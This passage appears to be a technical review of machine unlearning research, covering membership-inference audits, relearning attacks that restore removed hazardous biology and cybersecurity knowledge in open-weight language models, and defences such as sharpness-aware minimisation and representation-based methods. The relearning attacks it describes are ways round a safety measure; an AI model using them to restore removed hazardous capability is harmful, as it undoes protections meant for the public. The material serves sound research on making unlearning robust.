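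Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use membership inference to estimate how large ε must be. In each run, they include a random half of the candidate examples in training and leave out the rest. They then unlearn the included half, and an auditor guesses from the resulting model which examples had been included. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could do no better than chance.

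The auditor uses a stronger attack than a confidence threshold. It uses 50 earlier runs to learn the typical range of the model's confidence on each example in two cases: when the model had trained on the example and then unlearned it, and when it had never trained on it. It then checks which case better fits the new model. This also catches a model with suspiciously low confidence on an example, which a threshold would count as successful unlearning.

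One test on CIFAR-100 used the common method of just continuing to train on the retained data. Afterwards the model classified 93% of the retained images correctly, 59% of the forgotten ones and 53% of new ones. By accuracy, the forgotten images looked almost like new ones, but the auditor established that ε was at least 81.5. By a rough calculation from the audit's formula, that bound corresponds to getting about two thirds of the 3,000 guesses per run right, so the auditor did not have to identify every image. The bound is high because the small amounts of information leaked by each image add up.

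Sarmasarkar and colleagues report a sharp contrast with certified methods, with a bound of about zero for one that adds noise and limits the size of the weights. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. For certified methods, they grouped the candidates into six large batches to give the auditor a better chance of beating random guessing, and ran 100 tests. By their formula, even an auditor that was right every time could not have reported a bound above about 3.2 with this setup. A low bound also doesn't prove that little information leaks, because a better attack might find more.

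Not every uncertified method failed. One method, which alternated between training on retained data and raising the loss on the forget data, had a bound of zero in one setting, where the forget data came mostly from different classes than the retained data. The bound rose to 18 and then to 66 when the forgetting steps were less frequent.

The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method with a formal guarantee. The method updates the weights using the Hessian and then adds noise. Its proof requires a convex loss, one whose surface curves upwards everywhere, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the guarantee did not apply. An auditor who only checked that the owner had run this algorithm correctly would have approved it, which is a good reason to test the resulting models as well.

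## What contour plots of the forget data show about lasting forgetting

In a contour plot of the forget data, the loss should be high at the centre, where the unlearned network sits. Some researchers take a flat region around that point as a sign that the forgetting will last, because small weight changes there do not bring the loss back down.

A little further training can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone, a problem called relearning. It matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can train further. A model retrained without the forget data could also learn from new examples, so a returning ability doesn't prove that the knowledge was there all along. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore use a stricter test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They split the forget set into two parts so that one reveals little about the other. After unlearning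 the whole set, they train the model again on 80% of it and test the model on the other 20%. If the model can then answer questions about the 20%, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

Returning an unlearned network to its original weights always restores the knowledge. The forget loss is low at those weights, so any high plateau on the forget surface must end before reaching them. Yan and colleagues define the relearn margin as the smallest parameter change that restores the knowledge. This margin can't exceed the distance to the original weights, and it may be smaller. In the three-weight model, the unlearned weights (1, 2, 0) lie a distance of 1 from the original ones, and the forget loss there is 4. The smallest change that brings that loss back to zero is along the forget input (1, 1, 2) and ends at (4/3, 7/3, 2/3), about 0.82 away.

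### Training for a flat forget surface

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to widen the plateau during unlearning. Let A(θ) be the forgetting objective, which is low when the model has forgotten, and R(θ) the retained loss. Ordinary unlearning minimises A + λR, where λ sets the balance between them. Fan and colleagues instead solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of A(θ + δ) ] + λR(θ).

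The inner maximisation searches for the weight change δ, no longer than ρ, that undoes the most forgetting. The outer minimisation searches for weights at which even that change undoes little. This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help networks do better on new data. Suppose A is 0 at one setting of the weights but rises to 2 within a distance ρ, while at another it is 0.1 and rises only to 0.3. SAM leads to the second setting because it minimises the highest value of A within that distance, whereas ordinary minimisation leads to the first.

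Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so SAM uses the first-order answer,

δ = ρ∇A/‖∇A‖.

Each training step makes a short trial move in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the weights from before the move. To first order, this minimises A + ρ‖∇A‖, so it penalises steep slopes in A.

Fan and colleagues used SAM when training Zephyr to forget hazardous biology, with negative preference optimisation as the baseline. They plotted the loss on the forget data over two random directions. With the baseline, the loss was high at the centre but changed sharply nearby. With SAM, the surface was much smoother, and four other smoothing techniques had a similar effect.

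The loss surfaces of the original model, the baseline and the smoothed versions looked much alike on the retained data, and Fan and colleagues conclude that unlearning had little effect on those data. But the retained data were Wikipedia text, and the baseline model answered only 44% of general exam questions correctly. The same original model scored 57% after unlearning with RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of the forget text towards a random vector. The baseline therefore almost certainly lowered the model's score by at least 13 points, a drop that the plots on the retained data did not show.

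The next table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions, in percent, before and after relearning. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Version | Before | One pass, 20 examples | One pass, 60 examples | Three passes, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Random smoothing | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| Curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| Gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
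| Weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

All five smoothed versions resisted relearning better than the baseline, so smoothness was associated with resistance here. But after one pass over 60 examples, even the SAM version had regained most of what it had lost.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. RMU updates only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr's 32. When Fan and colleagues extended SAM's trial moves from those layers to layers 1 to 7, the forget surface became smoother and the model more resistant to relearning. The gain was modest: accuracy after three passes was 59%, compared with 64% for RMU without SAM.

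### Why a random slice can miss the way back

Relearning follows the gradient, and a random direction almost never aligns with it. Suppose the three-weight model had a million weights, and the forget input were zero for all the added ones. A random direction of length one would then typically have a component of only about 0.001 along the relearning direction. Moving a distance of 1 along the random direction would change the forget loss from 4 to between about 3.99 and 4.01. A plot over two such directions would look nearly flat at a loss of about 4, even though relearning could bring the loss to zero within a distance of 0.82. As with the worst-case directions discussed earlier, one has to search for the relearning direction rather than sample it at random.

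SAM's trial move follows the gradient. If relearning uses the exact opposite of the forgetting objective, as Fan and colleagues assume when deriving the method, the trial move is also the first relearning step. SAM therefore trains the network to withstand a move in a direction that their plots almost certainly leave out, which is a reason to credit the training method rather than the flatness they show.

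Their results partly support this. Of the techniques, random smoothing most directly flattens what a random slice displays, because it averages the forgetting objective over random weight changes. It did nearly as well as SAM after one pass over 20 examples, but after three passes accuracy had returned to 58%, compared with 41% for SAM. Both surfaces looked smooth, so the plots would not have predicted this gap. The gradient penalty fits less well, because it targets the slope much as SAM does but did no better than random smoothing.

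It is also unclear why SAM's protection extends as far as it does. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, while the Alpaca fine-tuning run described earlier moved a model's weights by 3.14, so SAM's perturbations can hardly have covered the whole region that relearning crosses. On the Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced recitation after relearning from 58.4 to 53.0, but it also reduced the score on retained knowledge from 35.5 to 23.9.

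Yan and colleagues also tested SAM on the Harry Potter books, with mixed results. After 100 steps of relearning, the recitation score was 15.6 with SAM and 20.6 without it, but the score for knowledge of the books was 35.4 with SAM and 34.1 without. When they removed parameter smoothing from PRISM, recitation after relearning rose from 6.8 to 16.7, while knowledge again hardly changed. Smoothing seems to have delayed the return of the exact wording more than that of the content. Fan and colleagues found that SAM helped with both recitation and knowledge on these books, so the difference may depend on how each group ran the relearning.

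A high plateau can also be a sign of damage. A model that produces nonsense has a high loss on the forget data, and small weight changes won't make it coherent. In Yan and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent, which simply raises the forget loss, looked extremely resistant by one measure, with knowledge of the books at only 2.1 after 100 steps of relearning. But its score on retained knowledge was 2.6, compared with 63.2 for PRISM. Lasting failure on the forget data is therefore of little use unless the model still works on other data after the same relearning.

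A more useful plot would use the relearning gradient, or the line from the unlearned model back to the original, as one axis. Either choice would include a direction in which the knowledge is likely to return, but it wouldn't be enough to establish whether the forgetting lasts. The gradient changes direction as the weights change, and the straight line may not be the shortest route to recovering the knowledge.

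### Measuring flatness with the basin ratio

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, measure the flatness of such plots with a basin ratio, the percentage of plotted losses within half a standard deviation of the loss at the centre. A higher ratio means a flatter surface. They computed it on filter-normalised slices of the loss surfaces of image classifiers.

If the standard deviation is calculated from the plotted losses, the ratio depends on the shape of the surface but not its vertical scale, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the loss changes little. For a loss that changes as cx² for x between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.30c, so the condition holds wherever x² is below about 0.15. That is 39% of the line, whether c is 0.01 or 100. The ratio also doesn't distinguish rises from falls, although on forget data only a fall in loss would suggest that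 knowledge is coming back.

Tang and Khanna sorted their forget sets by memorisation, meaning how much more often a network classifies an example correctly if it trained on that example. They unlearned each set by raising its loss while continuing to train on the retained data. This usually made the surfaces sharper, though networks trained with SAM usually stayed flatter than the others. On the most memorised examples, however, the ordinarily trained network became flatter after unlearning, so a forget surface can be flat without training for flatness. Tang and Khanna suspect that raising the forget loss undid some of the network's overfitting.

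They then briefly retrained each unlearned network on the forget set and measured how much its accuracy there rose. The next table shows the rise in percentage points, averaged over the three forget sets, at the smallest of three learning rates. Sharp MinMax is their own method, explained below.

| Unlearning method | Original training ordinary | Original training with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the forget loss | 8.6 | 10.3 |
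| The same, with SAM | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 | 15.1 |
| The same, with SAM | 8.3 | 8.8 |

Tang and Khanna's conclusion that SAM makes unlearning more resistant holds for SAM used during unlearning, which reduced the rise in 17 of their 18 comparisons. But using SAM in the original training increased the rise, also in 17 of 18. With the unlearning method that raises the forget loss, the network that used SAM throughout regained 9.3 points and the one that never used it regained 8.6, although the SAM network generally had the flatter surfaces. With Sharp MinMax, the SAM network regained less, 8.8 points against 13.1. Flatness therefore did not reliably predict which network would relearn more.

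Sharp MinMax challenges the idea that forgetting lasts because the forget surface is flat. It selects the weights that matter most to the forget data and makes the forgetting objective sharper in them. It trains the remaining weights on retained data, using SAM in the better version. That version relearned about as little as the method that used SAM for everything. Tang and Khanna suggest that the sharp region stays confined to the selected weights. In one of their experiments these were 10% of the total, so a random direction over all the weights would have about a tenth of its squared length in them, before any normalisation. A random slice could then look fairly flat even though the part responsible for forgetting was sharp.

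### Which changes relearning reverses

Xiao and colleagues explain relearning through the network's internal representations instead of the shape of its loss. They passed the forget text through Llama-3.1-8B and found the principal components of each layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

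For each component, Xiao and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the representations and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Several unlearning methods mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of these changes, but a smaller share of the changes to minor components. Xiao and colleagues argue that dominant components contain features common to many texts, so training on some of the forget data restores them for the rest. In their account, minor components contain details of individual texts, which other examples can't supply.

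They also derive an approximate rate. If σₖ² is the variance along component k, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where c is a positive constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it should have reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that representations respond linearly to weight changes, which is reasonable only for fairly small updates.

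The remedy is to remove the mean and the strongest components from the representations before computing the forgetting loss, which pushes the changes into the minor components. On hazardous questions about cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. One existing method cut this to 27.3%, but relearning brought it back to 55.8%. Removing the dominant components lowered accuracy after relearning only to 52.0%. Combining this removal with CIR, a technique that filters common directions out of each weight update, lowered it to 31.6%, compared with 37.2% for CIR alone.

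The choice of components matters. In a control similar to UNSC's random-subspace test, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead, and accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

They also interpret CIR in terms of curvature, which brings flat directions back in. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights a distance e along a direction in which the relearning loss has curvature λ around the original weights. With learning rate η, the distance left after T steps of relearning is about

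e · exp(−ηλT).

With ηT = 1, relearning leaves 2% of the change if λ is 4 and 96% if λ is 0.04. So flatness can make forgetting last, but only if the relearning loss is flat along the unlearning change itself. A slice in random directions around the unlearned model doesn't measure this. A flatter loss also requires a longer move to forget, which may do more harm elsewhere. In this quadratic model, raising the forget loss by 2 takes a move of length 1 when λ is 4 and of length 10 when λ is 0.04.

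Xiao and colleagues consider their approach more effective than smoothing the loss surface, but their full results are more mixed. On the cybersecurity questions, adding SAM to negative preference optimisation did not help: accuracy after relearning was 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it. But SAM combined with CIR reached 28.5% on those questions, better than the 31.6% for their own combination. On hazardous biology, their combination did better, with 26.4% compared with 31.4% for SAM and CIR.

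*Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) gives further reason to examine representations. It distinguishes reversible forgetting, in which performance collapses but the internal features largely survive, from irreversible forgetting, in which the features shift substantially. Scores based on the model's output look similar in both cases. Small weight changes near the output layer, much like the lowered class bias described earlier, can cause reversible forgetting.

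If we vary the input instead of the weights, flatness can even be a sign of incomplete forgetting. Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, in *REMIND*, compared the loss on a text with the loss on texts of similar meaning. Unlearned examples sat on flat plateaus, while retained and unseen examples lay in sharply curved basins, even where the losses on the examples themselves overlapped. A model that had never seen the unlearned examples should treat them like unseen ones, so the plateau suggests that the model was trained on them. This doesn't contradict the results on weight changes, but it means that flatness is not in itself a good sign.

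### Learning coefficients after unlearning

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Muhamed and Smith study unlearning with the local learning coefficient, which doesn't require choosing a slice. The coefficient is lower when the parameters can move more freely without raising the loss. They computed it separately for retained and forget data, and for individual layers, in small transformers with 1, 8 and 28 million parameters. The retained data were simple stories from the TinyStories collection, and the forget data came from Harry Potter.

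The unlearning methods changed the coefficient in different ways. Gradient ascent lowered it across all layers, which Muhamed and Smith interpret as indiscriminate damage. RMU made the layers' coefficients similar on forget data but kept them distinct on retained data. The coefficient jumped at the layer where RMU intervenes, so Muhamed and Smith could identify that layer from the measurements. Differences between methods grew with model size. *The Geometry of Forgetting* also reports that these patterns correlate with broader properties of unlearning, which makes the coefficient a promising diagnostic.

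The coefficient has one advantage over a random slice in testing for lasting forgetting, because the noisy training steps used to estimate it follow the gradient and can therefore find a path to lower loss that random directions would miss.

The same property makes a low estimate on forget data ambiguous. The theory behind the estimate assumes that the starting point is a minimum, but an unlearned model is usually far from a minimum of the forget loss. If the steps lead back to the forgotten knowledge, the average loss falls and so does the estimate, which can even become negative. A lower estimate could therefore mean either that the forget loss surface is flat or that nearby parameters restore the knowledge.

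Muhamed and Smith also check whether the layers keep the same ranking by coefficient after unlearning and then relearning, which shows how much of the network's structure the whole cycle preserves. Predicting relearning would require measuring the coefficient right after unlearning and comparing it, across many models, with how much knowledge later returns.
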